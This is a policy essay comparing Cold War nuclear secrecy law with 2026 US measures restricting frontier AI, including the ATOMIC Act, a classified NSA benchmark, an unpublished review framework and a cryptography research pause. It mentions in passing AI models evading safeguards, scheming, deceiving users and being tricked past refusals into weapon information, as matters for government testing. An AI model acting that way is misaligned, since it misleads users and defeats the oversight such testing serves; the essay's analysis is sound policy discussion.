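Many Americans left nuclear policy to the president. Sudha Setty, a law professor, traces this deference to the Depression and the Second World War, when people came to accept that federal experts should decide complicated questions of security. Her comments appear in Rindzevičiūtė, Falcone and colleagues (2023), *Roundtable Review 15-11*, a discussion of Wellerstein's book *Restricted Data* (2021). She gives the example of a 1953 case, unrelated to atomic energy, in which the Supreme Court let the Air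 Force withhold an accident report from both the trial judge and the widows of three civilians killed in a plane crash. The report, which became public in the 1990s, contained evidence of negligence but no military secrets.

Most Americans also seem to have agreed with the policy. Wellerstein thinks Truman had little choice but to approve the hydrogen bomb once the public had heard of it. Michael Falcone, another contributor to the roundtable, concludes from the book that openness is quite separate from pacifism. He adds that journalists often ignored proposals for international cooperation and asked only whether somebody was about to give away "the secret". But secrecy helped produce this agreement. People who supported the hydrogen bomb in early 1950 had not read the advisers' 1949 report, and the AEC had told the public for years that its tests were harmless. Consensus is therefore a weaker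 alternative explanation for the lack of debate than it first appears.

A third possibility is that the subject was too difficult for the public. Robert Dahl criticized atomic secrecy in his 1953 essay but doubted that openness would solve the problem. He wrote that "secrecy or no", atomic energy seemed to present choices that "defy wide popular understanding and control" (quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *The Well-Read Wonk on Democracy & the Bomb*, 2016).

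Dahl returned to this in *Controlling Nuclear Weapons: Democracy versus Guardianship* (1985). Guardianship is the old idea, found in Plato, that a specially qualified minority should rule. Dahl's guardians would need to understand the public good, be willing to pursue it, and know how to achieve it. He thought Americans had in practice handed nuclear strategy to such a group without deciding to. He objected that its members were experts only on the technical questions. An engineer may know how accurate a missile is without knowing how many deaths a country should risk to defend an ally.

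On this view, the difficulty of the subject helps explain why citizens stayed out of the debate but does not justify leaving them out. The dispute over missile defense suggests that public explanation can reduce the difficulty. Radar and decoys are hard subjects, but senators and voters could form a view once scientists had explained them in public. Secrecy makes technical subjects harder for outsiders by silencing some of the people best able to explain them, so the effect of difficulty, too, cannot be fully separated from the effect of the law.

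### The president's control over use

The president alone can order a nuclear strike, and publishing every atomic secret would not change that. In a book reviewed by the Carnegie Endowment (2010), the historian Garry Wills argued that the bomb itself had enlarged the presidency and reduced Congress to "an executor of the executive". He saw secrecy as one part of this shift of power.

Elaine Scarry, a Harvard professor, went further in *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014). She argued that the Constitution requires both Congress and the population to consent to war. In a conventional war the population has a practical veto, because soldiers can refuse to fight and workers can refuse to supply them. Launching missiles takes only a few people, so the veto disappears. She concluded that nuclear weapons are incompatible with democracy, regardless of how much the public knows about them.

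Her critics accept that power is concentrated more readily than they accept her account of it. Kirkus Reviews complained that she never explained how Congress's votes to authorize military action since 1941 differ significantly from formal declarations of war. *Bomb Control*, in Issues in Science and Technology, objected that she overlooked decades of struggle over arms control in and around the government. The test ban supports that objection, because scientists, voters and senators helped limit what presidents could do with nuclear weapons, though they had no say in using them.

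Van Buuren also finds that presidential control is less necessary than its defenders assume. A president may have only minutes to respond to incoming missiles, but usually has longer to decide whether to use nuclear weapons first. In 1985 the United States estimated that it would have two or three days to decide whether to use them against a Soviet attack on Europe, which would have been enough time to involve some legislators.

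The public has long known that the president has this power, yet Congress has rarely discussed it. According to DiPippa's *Nuclear Weapons, the War Powers, and the Constitution*, a congressional committee considered limits on it in November 2017 for the first time in more than forty years. This is some of the best evidence that secrecy was not the only reason nuclear policy went undebated, because legislators neglected the question even though its central fact was public.

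Deterrence also keeps voters from knowing whether a candidate would use nuclear weapons, and no classification law is responsible for that. Van Buuren points out that a candidate who would never use them, but wants to deter enemies, has to sound exactly like one who would. Voters cannot tell the two apart, and declassifying documents before the election would not help.

Wellerstein's main argument in *Restricted Data* is that nuclear secrecy did not follow automatically from the bomb. People built it through particular decisions and changed it as their fears shifted from German scientists to the Soviet Union and later to terrorists. The Atomic Energy Act was one of their tools, along with clearances, code names, hidden budgets and misleading stories. Officials could also control information by releasing some facts to defend the secrecy of others. But in his reply to Rindzevičiūtė and colleagues,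 Wellerstein said he found it hard to disentangle the large-scale results of secrecy from other social and historical forces, so his work does not support assigning the 1946 Act a precise share of the blame.

### What a democracy may keep secret

Defenders of atomic secrecy can accept much of this history and still want the rule to slow the spread of nuclear weapons. Abdul Qadeer Khan obtained stolen centrifuge designs from a European enrichment program. The designs helped Pakistan build a bomb, and Iran, Libya and North Korea later bought from his network. Wellerstein considers the value of secrets "overblown" because materials and politics are larger obstacles. But Khan's customers evidently thought designs were worth paying for, and delaying a weapons program by even a few years can matter.

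Preventing other countries from building a bomb is a good reason to hide how centrifuges and warheads work, but it gives little reason to hide the arsenal's size or cost. Van Buuren thinks governments could limit this kind of secrecy to technical matters if they specified exactly which information could help another country build a bomb. Secrecy meant to keep weapons safe from attack or to keep threats believable is harder to limit, because nobody can tell how much is enough.

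In 1997 a commission created by Congress and led by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan proposed treating secrecy as a kind of government regulation. Moynihan's *Chairman's Foreword* called it the "ultimate mode" of regulation. An ordinary agency has to publish its rules, and citizens can challenge them in court, but citizens aren't told what secrecy keeps from them. The commission wanted a statute to limit secrecy, but Congress did not enact it. Under the plan, described in the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Moynihan Commission calls overhaul secrecy system*, information would have become public after 10 years unless an agency certified that it still needed protection, and after 30 years unless the agency could demonstrate that release would cause harm.

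Larry Combest, the Moynihan Commission's vice chairman, warned in his own foreword that a hostile intelligence service could search files released in bulk for clues about American methods and sources. He thought the government's obligation to its informants was at least as strong as the moral case for openness.

Moynihan observed that atomic energy was almost the only field in which secrecy already had a basis in statute. The history of the Atomic Energy Act suggests that a statute restrains officials only if it sets limits for them.

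In *Democratic Secrecy* (1999), the political theorist Dennis Thompson sets out a more exact test. He argues that citizens may want policies that work only in secret, but they cannot hold officials to account for policies they cannot see. He proposes keeping particular facts secret while deciding in public which kinds of facts may be secret, and why. For example, voters could openly agree that the navy should hide its submarines' positions, without being told those positions. Drawing on Thompson, Van Buuren adds that the government must eventually publish what it has hidden.

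The Atomic Energy Act partly passes this test. Congress held public hearings on atomic energy in 1945 and 1946, and anyone could read the definition of Restricted Data. McMahon's 1949 speech on whether to hide the size of the stockpile came close to what Thompson recommends. But Congress never openly decided whether the law covered private research, and it did not require eventual publication. When the Energy Department classified the Argonne scientists' letter to Senator Glenn in 1979, it cut off the discussion that, in Thompson's view, makes secrecy acceptable.

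### How strong the evidence is

The case against secrecy in general is considerably stronger than the case against the born-secret rule.

| Claimed effect | Secrecy in general | The born-secret rule itself |
|---|---|---|
| It withheld facts that people needed | Strong evidence | Weak on whether officials hid the facts at all, stronger on how long they stayed hidden |
| It excluded people from decisions | Strong evidence | Weak, since Britain excluded as many without it |
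| It deterred citizens from speaking | Strong for technical writing, weak for policy in general | Strong for private technical work, which ordinary classification did not cover |
| It changed what the government decided | Weak for major decisions, with one suggestive smaller case | No clear case |

The rule probably limited public knowledge most by keeping facts hidden for longer. Van Buuren cites a finding that American nuclear documents take 57 years on average to become public. Slow reviewers and cautious agencies would cause some of that delay under any system, but the ban on automatic declassification of Restricted Data makes delay the default.

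How much the law deterred speech is harder to measure, because people who decide not to write something rarely leave a record. The clearest cases involve technical detail, such as the paragraphs *Scientific American* cut from Bethe's article and the ideas that outsiders in the 1950s did not dare to publish. Millions of people argued about the test ban and the freeze without apparent fear of prosecution. But secrecy can discourage even people who face no legal risk. When the president's control of nuclear weapons became an issue around the time of the Trump administration, Wellerstein found even experts too willing to say that they did not know enough to judge. He thought they knew enough, and noticed that they did not cite their ignorance as a reason for less secrecy. Officials can exploit this reluctance. Interviewed for the article *Is Nuclear Secrecy Worth the Costs?*, Hall argues that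 politicians too easily put off basic questions about nuclear policy by calling the subject too sensitive.

The best example of a decision that disclosure may have changed is a small one, the cancellation of Timberwind, a secret Pentagon program to build a nuclear-powered rocket. *The New York Times* revealed the program in April 1991. The government soon declassified it and then ended it, according to Secrecy News' *Nuclear Secrecy* (2021). Publicity may have led to the cancellation, but the Cold War was also ending and many military programs were losing support.

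Other disclosures changed much less. Steven Aftergood, who wrote the *Secrecy News* article, watched Hazel O'Leary's openness initiative closely in the 1990s and admired it. But he agreed with Wellerstein that its lasting impact was limited, and he thought facts like those she released had less influence on politics than ever. Moynihan gave an older example of officials ignoring open information. In 1960 researchers surveyed 1,000 Cubans and found overwhelming support for Fidel Castro. American agencies received the public results, but the government still invaded in 1961, hoping to start an uprising. Moynihan suspected that officials might have paid more attention to the survey if it had been secret.

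If Congress had passed McMahon's first bill instead of the rewrite, the AEC would probably still have found a way to hide the number of bombs, and Truman would probably still have approved the hydrogen bomb. The clearest difference would have been that people outside the government, such as Bethe's editors and Morland, had a much stronger case for printing what they wanted.

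## Secrecy rules that reach frontier AI, 2024–2026

As of early December 2026, no federal law makes information about AI secret from the moment it exists, and none of the main bills in Congress would do so. The Atomic Energy Act does cover nuclear information, even when someone produces it with AI. The government has still restricted some information about AI through an executive order, an unpublished agreement with companies, an export letter and private requests.

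Congress has passed few AI laws of any kind. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's selective list, showed only one in August, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, on intimate images published without consent. The proposal closest to the born-secret rule is probably H.R. 3919, a House bill on advanced AI that hostile actors might steal. It covers private companies' systems, including those that match human experts in nuclear matters or hacking. But a system falls under the bill only after an official determines that its theft would gravely threaten national security, whereas Restricted Data is secret without any such decision.

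Executive-order classification does not cover most private AI work either. Officials can classify only information that the government owns or controls, or has produced or commissioned. A company's model weights, the numbers learned in training that determine the model's behavior, normally meet none of these conditions. But if a government agency tests the model, officials can classify the results.

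### The Atomic Energy Act and chatbots

Whether information is Restricted Data depends on its subject, so a chatbot's answer could qualify. Zhang and Henderson, in *AI “Born Secret”?*, an analysis by two Princeton researchers, argue roughly as follows:

1. The Act covers nuclear weapons information that private people work out for themselves.
2. In the *Progressive* case of 1979, a judge blocked a magazine article built from public sources because the author had combined ideas that nobody had published together.
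3. A model that combines public sources into instructions for a bomb may therefore be communicating Restricted Data.
4. If anyone can download a model's weights and retrieve such instructions from them, the weights themselves, or some of them, may have been secret since training put the information there.
5. If the developer keeps the weights private and can filter the model's answers, perhaps only the answers are secret.

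Zhang and Henderson also think a company's own warnings could help show that it had "reason to believe" its model would cause harm, which can be enough for a conviction under the Act. In October 2024, Anthropic wrote that frontier models had come much closer to posing real risks in several fields, including nuclear weapons. A prosecutor could cite that statement as evidence that the company knew what its model might reveal.

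The argument fits the wording of the Act's definition, but Zhang and Henderson are too confident in seeing "a high chance" of liability for such an answer. The *Progressive* order was only preliminary, and the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy would first have to determine that the answer was Restricted Data. A court would also have to decide who is communicating when a user tricks a model into giving an answer that its developer trained it to refuse.

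Zhang and Henderson's reasoning about open weights might also apply to private weights if a determined user can get bomb instructions from a filtered model. They describe safeguards added after training as "fairly porous". Classifying only part of a model would be difficult, because engineers cannot reliably identify which weights hold a particular piece of physics. And because a leak does not declassify Restricted Data, a model could remain legally secret after millions of people had downloaded it.

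Zhang and Henderson discuss only weapon design, but the Act also covers the "utilization" of weapons. A chatbot's estimate of how many warheads the country keeps at a particular base could therefore fall within the same definition as a bomb design. Officials have generally taken no action when people publish such estimates. But if a cautious developer trained its model to avoid everything in the definition, the model would be less useful to someone arguing about nuclear policy.

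The Atomic Energy Act could also limit how states regulate AI. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made AI developers liable for mass-casualty events, including those caused with nuclear weapons their models helped build. The governor vetoed it. Zhang and Henderson think the Act might have overridden the bill's nuclear provisions anyway, because federal law may already govern that area exclusively. They want the federal government to tell developers clearly when a model raises questions about nuclear secrets. They note that private conversations with officials may work for a few large companies but not for smaller ones.

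Zhang and Henderson also question whether restricting information is the right approach. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed an atomic bomb on paper from public sources to show that the government needed to guard plutonium better. They suggest that if any chatbot user could soon produce such a design, governments might do better to focus on later steps toward a weapon.

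### The ATOMIC Act

In July 2026 Representatives Celeste Maloy and Sara Jacobs introduced the *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act* (ATOMIC Act), a U.S. House bill that would bring Restricted Data into AI testing. It would direct the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, to set up a program for evaluating advanced AI.

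Under the proposed ATOMIC Act, scientists at the national laboratories would test whether AI models generate sensitive nuclear information, evade safeguards or behave deceptively. According to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act* (2026), the bill would apply to developers that have invested at least $2 billion in AI over the previous five years. These developers would have to give the laboratories secure access and technical information, and the government would protect their trade secrets.

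Deseret News (2026) reported that the bill's list of "AI nuclear incidents" includes a model generating Restricted Data. The list also includes loss of control over nuclear weapons or materials, a foreign adversary's unauthorized access to the AI system, and "scheming behavior" related to weapons or nuclear facilities. A model could therefore cause an incident by producing Restricted Data that only a tester saw, which follows the logic of the born-secret rule.

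The bill would not widen the definition of Restricted Data or create a new crime of generating it. An aide to Maloy told Deseret News that the aim was research, and that lawmakers could discuss limits on AI later. Testing at the national laboratories makes sense because their staff have clearances and knowledge of what is secret. Most AI company employees lack both, so a developer might learn that its model had failed a test but not which part of the answer was the problem.

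The Energy Department would report to Congress within a year on the risks it had found, and annually after that. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, whereas Restricted Data has never had such a deadline.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump issued *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which is Executive Order 14409, on June 2. The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models", after consulting other officials.

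The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for reviewing these models. A developer could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners". The developer and the government would choose these partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure could use the model to strengthen their defenses. Trump added that this part of the order did not authorize a mandatory license or official clearance for publishing or releasing AI models.

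The administration's main reason was the danger of cyberattacks. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists protecting critical infrastructure and keeping the country's lead in AI as goals. The order also mentions theft by foreign adversaries. Another good reason to keep the benchmark secret, which the order does not give, is that developers could train models to pass published tests, and attackers could learn from them which abilities the NSA considered most dangerous.

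In the Federation of American Scientists proposal *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu accepts classified testing but objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. No independent expert can catch mistakes. Liu suggests that research centers that already do secret work for the Pentagon, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, should check the assessments. She also wants a civilian agency to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, because companies currently can't tell whether they qualify. The NSA could adopt both proposals without revealing any test questions.

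### The review framework that the White House did not publish

According to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026), the White House announced that the framework was ready by the August 1 deadline but would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it. On August 4, officials discussed the framework at the White House with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other large companies, which agreed to take part.

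Most of the details come from people familiar with the talks, whom Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, and other reporters interviewed or cited. They described these terms:

- The framework covers closed models (those whose weights the developer keeps private) that are state-of-the-art and pose a national security risk. Officials had not clearly defined either condition.
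- Developers can submit a model for up to 30 days before release, when it is as close to finished as possible.
- Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review.
- During the review the model stays in a high-security environment that records access in detail, and the company limits its own employees' use of it.

Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) also reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that open models are exempt from review. This spares some smaller companies a review, but it also exempts the Chinese open models that worry Washington. Some open-model developers feared that customers would prefer closed models that appeared to have government approval. Stan (2026) noted in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that most of these developers had not been shown the framework before it took effect.

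Critics with different politics objected to the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants stronger AI rules, called the framework a rulebook for protecting the public and wrote, "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who generally opposes heavy regulation, called it a "de facto licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat whom Nolan also quotes, wanted civilian officials to govern AI so that people could observe and question their decisions. She objected to having this work "buried inside the national security apparatus."

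Supporters of the review can argue that the NSA has the best staff for this work. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, considers it the only federal agency able to test the most capable models thoroughly. This is a reason to use the agency's experts, but little reason to hide which models need a review, how long it takes or how a developer can dispute the result. The European Union's AI Office can also demand access to models, but RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* notes that a published law sets out its powers.

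The organization Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and sued. By mid-September the government had released 132 pages, which revealed very little, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). The framework was still unpublished in October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described it as a de facto licensing system. It was not clear which models it covered, who could read it, or whether participating companies could share their models with foreign governments.

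There was still no sign of publication by early December. On December 6, VandeHei reported that the NSA examined unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, "like a secret regulatory regime", and that the administration had rejected or pulled back several. He approved of the administration's general approach, but he did not name the models and said it was unclear why officials kept the reviews quiet. If his report is right, a nominally voluntary review has stopped the release of some models, and users, competitors and most of Congress cannot judge whether the reasons were good.

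### The export letter of June 12

In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a general-use model in the same class as Mythos 5, which it had offered to a smaller group because of its hacking ability. Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to "suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by any foreign national". The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic cut off all its customers to avoid breaking the order.

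According to RUSI, the government justified the order by citing technologies "essential to the national security of the United States" and a flaw that might let adversaries get around the model's safeguards. Anthropic disagreed with the government about the flaw. An urgent order could be reasonable if a model was about to help foreign attackers and its safeguards did not work, but outsiders could not tell how serious the problem was.

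The letter was an export control, so it restricted who could use the models without making any information about them secret. People could still discuss Fable 5 and criticize the government's decision. But outside researchers often need access to a model to check its developer's claims, and for a time they lost that access too.

In late June, while the ban was still in force, Sherman (2026) argued in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* that export controls had historically worked much worse on software and data than on physical goods. This order took effect quickly because Anthropic ran the models on computers it controlled and could switch off access. If people had already downloaded the weights, a letter to the company could not have recalled those copies.

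The government later at least partly relaxed the ban. After meeting AI executives at the G7 summit in France, Trump said that Anthropic was no longer a national security threat, and the company began working with the White House on a way to judge how serious a model's flaws are. According to Nolan, the British government's AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5 in July, so some foreigners had access again.

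The episode left open whether making, distributing and using a frontier model is constitutionally protected expression. Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst quoted in thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5*, thinks the courts will ultimately have to decide. He considers it important that the technology is a large *language* model. The government could reply that it was restricting a tool that can break into computers, and that the tool's use of language doesn't make it speech. The reasoning in the Justice Department's 1978 opinion on cryptography exports would probably protect a researcher's paper about a model better than a company's right to sell access to one.

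### The request to pause cryptography research

The government's most recent restriction concerns cryptography, which protects bank transfers, private messages and most other internet traffic. In the summer of 2026, AI companies began privately telling the NSA and the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, VandeHei reports, but thought they might be able to with enough computing power. Officials asked them to pause the work. One fear was that China would steal the results, since the companies are responsible for their own security.

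In *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Geo News, two unnamed sources said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused the work at the NSA's request. Anthropic's work had been on hold since October, and Google's had nearly stopped in November. VandeHei was less sure that all the companies had complied.

On December 2 the NSA urged organizations to move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. Three days later Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some widely used cryptography while testing unreleased models. The companies said that the weaknesses did not affect the federal post-quantum standards or immediately threaten the public, and that they had consulted the government closely on "what to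 disclose and when".

The companies said they were restricting access to this research but did not announce a pause. They argued that testing their models' cryptographic abilities shows what a model can do before its release and gives defenders time to act, and that American labs were not the only ones doing research. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, the companies will not publish their methods.

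In one way, officials handled this better than the nuclear program handled radiation near Hanford in 1949. The public learned about the hazard and how to respond, while the technical details that would help an attacker stayed secret. But the warning came months after officials first heard of the problem. The post-quantum standards were already available, so banks and hospitals could have used those months to start replacing their systems.

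Officials had reasons to wait. A foreign intelligence service can learn where to look from a vague warning, as Georgy Flyorov did in 1942 from the disappearance of fission papers. Such a warning can also cause alarm. The price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply after the December announcement. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the government and the companies then coordinated their statements to calm people.

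Reuters reported that the NSA was also considering stricter rules. People in the AI industry might need security clearances for sensitive cryptography research, and the agency would see significant findings first. Companies would have to make it harder for customers to search for weaknesses in encryption. It was not clear whether these would be legal requirements or who would enforce them.

The NSA would need a legal basis for requiring security clearances. The government rarely requires them for theoretical science, and the executive order on classification normally doesn't cover a company's own discovery. The NSA might gain control through contracts, as the AEC did with reactor companies, or rely on persuasion, as the NSA mostly did with academic cryptographers in the 1970s.

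One of Reuters' sources said some foreign cryptographers might have their own work classified and lose the right to read it. This can already happen under the Atomic Energy Act. AI companies employ many foreign experts, so they would have to seek exemptions or give the work to Americans.

The security researcher Christopher Soghoian thinks the plan will fail because foreign companies will do the research anyway. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he said. Atomic scientists made much the same argument in 1945. But secrecy can be worthwhile even if it only causes delay, especially while organizations are still replacing vulnerable systems.

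American researchers could also lose much of their advantage by pausing while others continue. One of Reuters' sources said that the pause had already lasted nearly two months at Anthropic, and that some estimates put Chinese models only about 90 days behind American ones. The lead in cryptography may differ from this general lead.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and said the government was right to decide "who sees what when". He described encryption as a special case, so his position does not imply that officials should decide who may see other AI research.

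It is hard to know how voluntary the companies' cooperation is. The NSA reviews their unreleased models, and in June the Commerce Department showed that it could make a company withdraw a product within days. A company that depends on the government's goodwill may treat a request much like an order.

### Comparison with Restricted Data

| | Automatic? | Private work covered? | Time limit | Review |
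|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted Data | Yes, under the Atomic Energy Act | Yes, as the Energy Department reads the Act, but no court has finally decided | None | The Energy Department can declassify. A court can consider the matter if the government sues or prosecutes |
| NSA benchmark for AI models | No, officials classify it | The NSA tests private models, but the secret is its own test | None in the order | The NSA's director sets and applies the threshold. The order creates no right to sue |
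| Unpublished review framework | No, the White House chose not to release it | Yes, for developers that take part | Up to 30 days for access before release, none for the secrecy | No published appeal process. Outsiders can sue for the records |
| Export letter | No, it named two models | Yes | None reported | The government relaxed it after talks with the company. A court challenge was possible |
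| Cryptography request | No, officials asked companies to pause | Yes | None reported | None reported |

Unlike the Atomic Energy Act, none of the AI restrictions makes a whole subject secret in advance. A student who discovers a better way to train a model can publish it without asking anyone, and the restrictions don't cover most information about how companies want their models to behave.

In another respect, AI policy is less open than atomic policy. Anyone can read the definition of Restricted Data, but the public can't read the framework for reviewing AI models, and officials privately asked companies to pause cryptography research. The classified benchmark could pass Dennis Thompson's test for democratic secrecy, because people can learn from the order that the benchmark exists and what it measures. The unpublished framework does much worse on that test, because people can't see the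 rules they would need to debate.

### The White House accord and the bills in Congress

On September 29, 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with Trump. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general.) Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The government is due to set minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027. Auditors could check claims that the public currently has to take on trust, but the reported commitments do not include publishing the auditors' findings.

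Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads the task force that sets these deadlines. He also oversees the NSA, and VandeHei thinks the agency's hidden role in AI safety almost certainly influenced Trump's choice of Clayton. An intelligence official therefore oversees even the more public part of the administration's policy. Trahan objected to this arrangement, and her FRONTIER Act would instead put a civilian agency in charge of overseeing frontier AI.

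Other bills combine public disclosure with confidential government access. Senator Mark Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) aims to improve the tracking of AI incidents and risks. According to PolicyRisk's summary of the bill, *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*, developers would have to list their frontier models in a public registry. They would also have to give the NSA each model's weights at least 21 days before release, or pay at least $100,000 for each day the model remained available.

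This would be stricter than the current framework, because developers could not refuse. It would also be more open, because the duties, deadlines and penalties would be in a public law. But the NSA would hold copies of the weights of every important American model, so a single theft from the agency could be extremely damaging.

The AI Incident Reporting Act would require developers to report incidents to the government and add details as they learned more. The Office of Rep. Moran says the bill protects sensitive, classified and security-relevant information, and lets agencies share reports with the intelligence community. Such protections make sense for an unfixed flaw that attackers could exploit. But "sensitive" is a broad word, and the AEC once withheld reports on human experiments because it feared lawsuits and bad publicity. How much the public learned would depend largely on whether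 officials had to release the rest of a report when only part of it was dangerous.

None of these bills had become law by early December. Any that do not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

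## Would classifying frontier AI close the debate about its values?

None of the 2026 measures makes all AI research secret, but the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz say an official told them the government could do this. In December 2024, Andreessen said that meetings with the Biden administration that May had left him "very scared", according to TechCrunch's *Why Marc Andreessen was ‘very scared’ after meeting with the Biden administration* (2024). He said officials told him that the government had classified whole areas of physics during the Cold War, which then disappeared from public view, and that it could do the same to the mathematics behind AI.

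Horowitz remembers a more limited claim. In The Innermost Loop's *A Conversation with Ben Horowitz*, he recalls telling a White House official that restricting AI models meant outlawing mathematics. The official answered, "We did that in the '40s around nuclear physics," and added that some of it was still classified. It isn't clear which official this was, since the two investors met several, including the White House chief of staff, according to Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI*.

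Horowitz's history is roughly right, because in 1946 Congress did make the physics of bombs and reactors secret. Andreessen's goes too far, since by the end of 1948 the AEC had opened mathematics and most physics that did not involve fission or weapons. Secrecy is a poor explanation for the startlingly slow progress Horowitz sees in fundamental physics since the time of Einstein and von Neumann, because physicists could publish freely on relativity and most of particle physics. The Biden administration never tried anything similar with AI. Its 2023 order made developers report on their largest training runs but did not make research secret.

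### Four premises

The argument that such a law would close public debate about the values of AI systems has four premises:

1. A rule that makes a whole subject secret would cover documents about what AI should value, as well as techniques for building it.
2. People can't argue usefully about those values without facts that the rule would hide.
3. A few overseers with clearances can't decide such questions for everyone else.
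4. The secrecy would continue after the reasons for it had gone.

"Values" here means whom an AI system should serve, what it should refuse, how it should weigh conflicting interests, and who decides these things. If all four premises are true, these decisions would pass to people with security clearances. But the law would do much less damage if the public can argue well without the classified facts, or if overseers can speak for the public.

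### A hypothetical statute

Suppose Congress borrowed the wording of the Atomic Energy Act and made secret "all data concerning the design, training or utilization" of frontier models. Like the rule on Restricted Data, this statute would apply no matter who produced the data, and the data would stay secret until an official released it.

| Item | Why the statute would cover it | What the public would lose |
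|---|---|---|
| Model weights | They embody the model's design | The chance to download and study American models |
| A training method | It concerns training, even if a student invented it | The freedom to publish the method or check someone else's |
| A test of whether a model can help someone make a weapon | It concerns what people could use the model for | The dangerous details, which few people need, and the overall result, which many do |
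| A behavior specification | Developers use it in training | The rules that the model should follow |
| An incident report | It describes the model in use | Evidence of whether the model follows the rules |
| A user's own observations | The user is utilizing the model | A safe way to publish evidence of bias or deceit |

Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec are public documents that state how the companies' models should behave. They contain little that would help a rival build a better model, but this statute would cover them because of their subject. Similarly, in 1949 the government classified the moral objections to the hydrogen bomb along with estimates of whether the bomb would work.

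The statute's literal wording would also cover the conversations of more than a billion users. No government could enforce that, and officials would presumably ignore nearly all of these conversations. The risk would fall on someone like a journalist who collects ten thousand answers to show that a model favors its developer. Each answer might be harmless, but a prosecutor could claim that the combination revealed something new, as the government did about Howard Morland's article.

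If the statute copied the Atomic Energy Act's penalties, the journalist would be guilty only if they intended to harm the country or had "reason to believe" that harm would follow. That may be weak protection. Zhang and Henderson point out that the judge in Morland's case seems to have assumed the publisher had "reason to believe" this once he found the article potentially harmful.

Officials might apply the law sensibly. The Energy Department presumes that basic science is unclassified, and an agency in charge of AI could release every behavior specification on the first day. But each revision would also be secret until the agency released it, so an administration could hide a change in a model's rules by doing nothing, as administrations have done with the size of the nuclear stockpile.

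Congress could write a better draft that exempts any document stating how a model should behave, along with all discussion of it. But the public would still lack most of the evidence it needs to judge whether a model behaves as the document describes. Suppose a specification states that a model never deceives users, and a secret test shows that it does so in one conversation in a thousand. Voters could debate how much honesty matters, but not whether that rate is acceptable in a medical adviser, because they would not know the rate. They also would not know whether government customers had received a version with different rules.

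### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic raised some questions about values that can be debated with few secret facts and others that require many. American defense and intelligence agencies had used the company's model, Claude, since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. Anthropic's terms for the military allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two.

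Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thought that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake might do. On surveillance, the company argued that AI makes things possible that existing law does not address. Anyone can consider the surveillance argument without a clearance, but the argument about autonomous weapons depends on how often Claude makes mistakes, which outsiders can't judge without test results.

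On February 24, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told Amodei that other vendors had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk.

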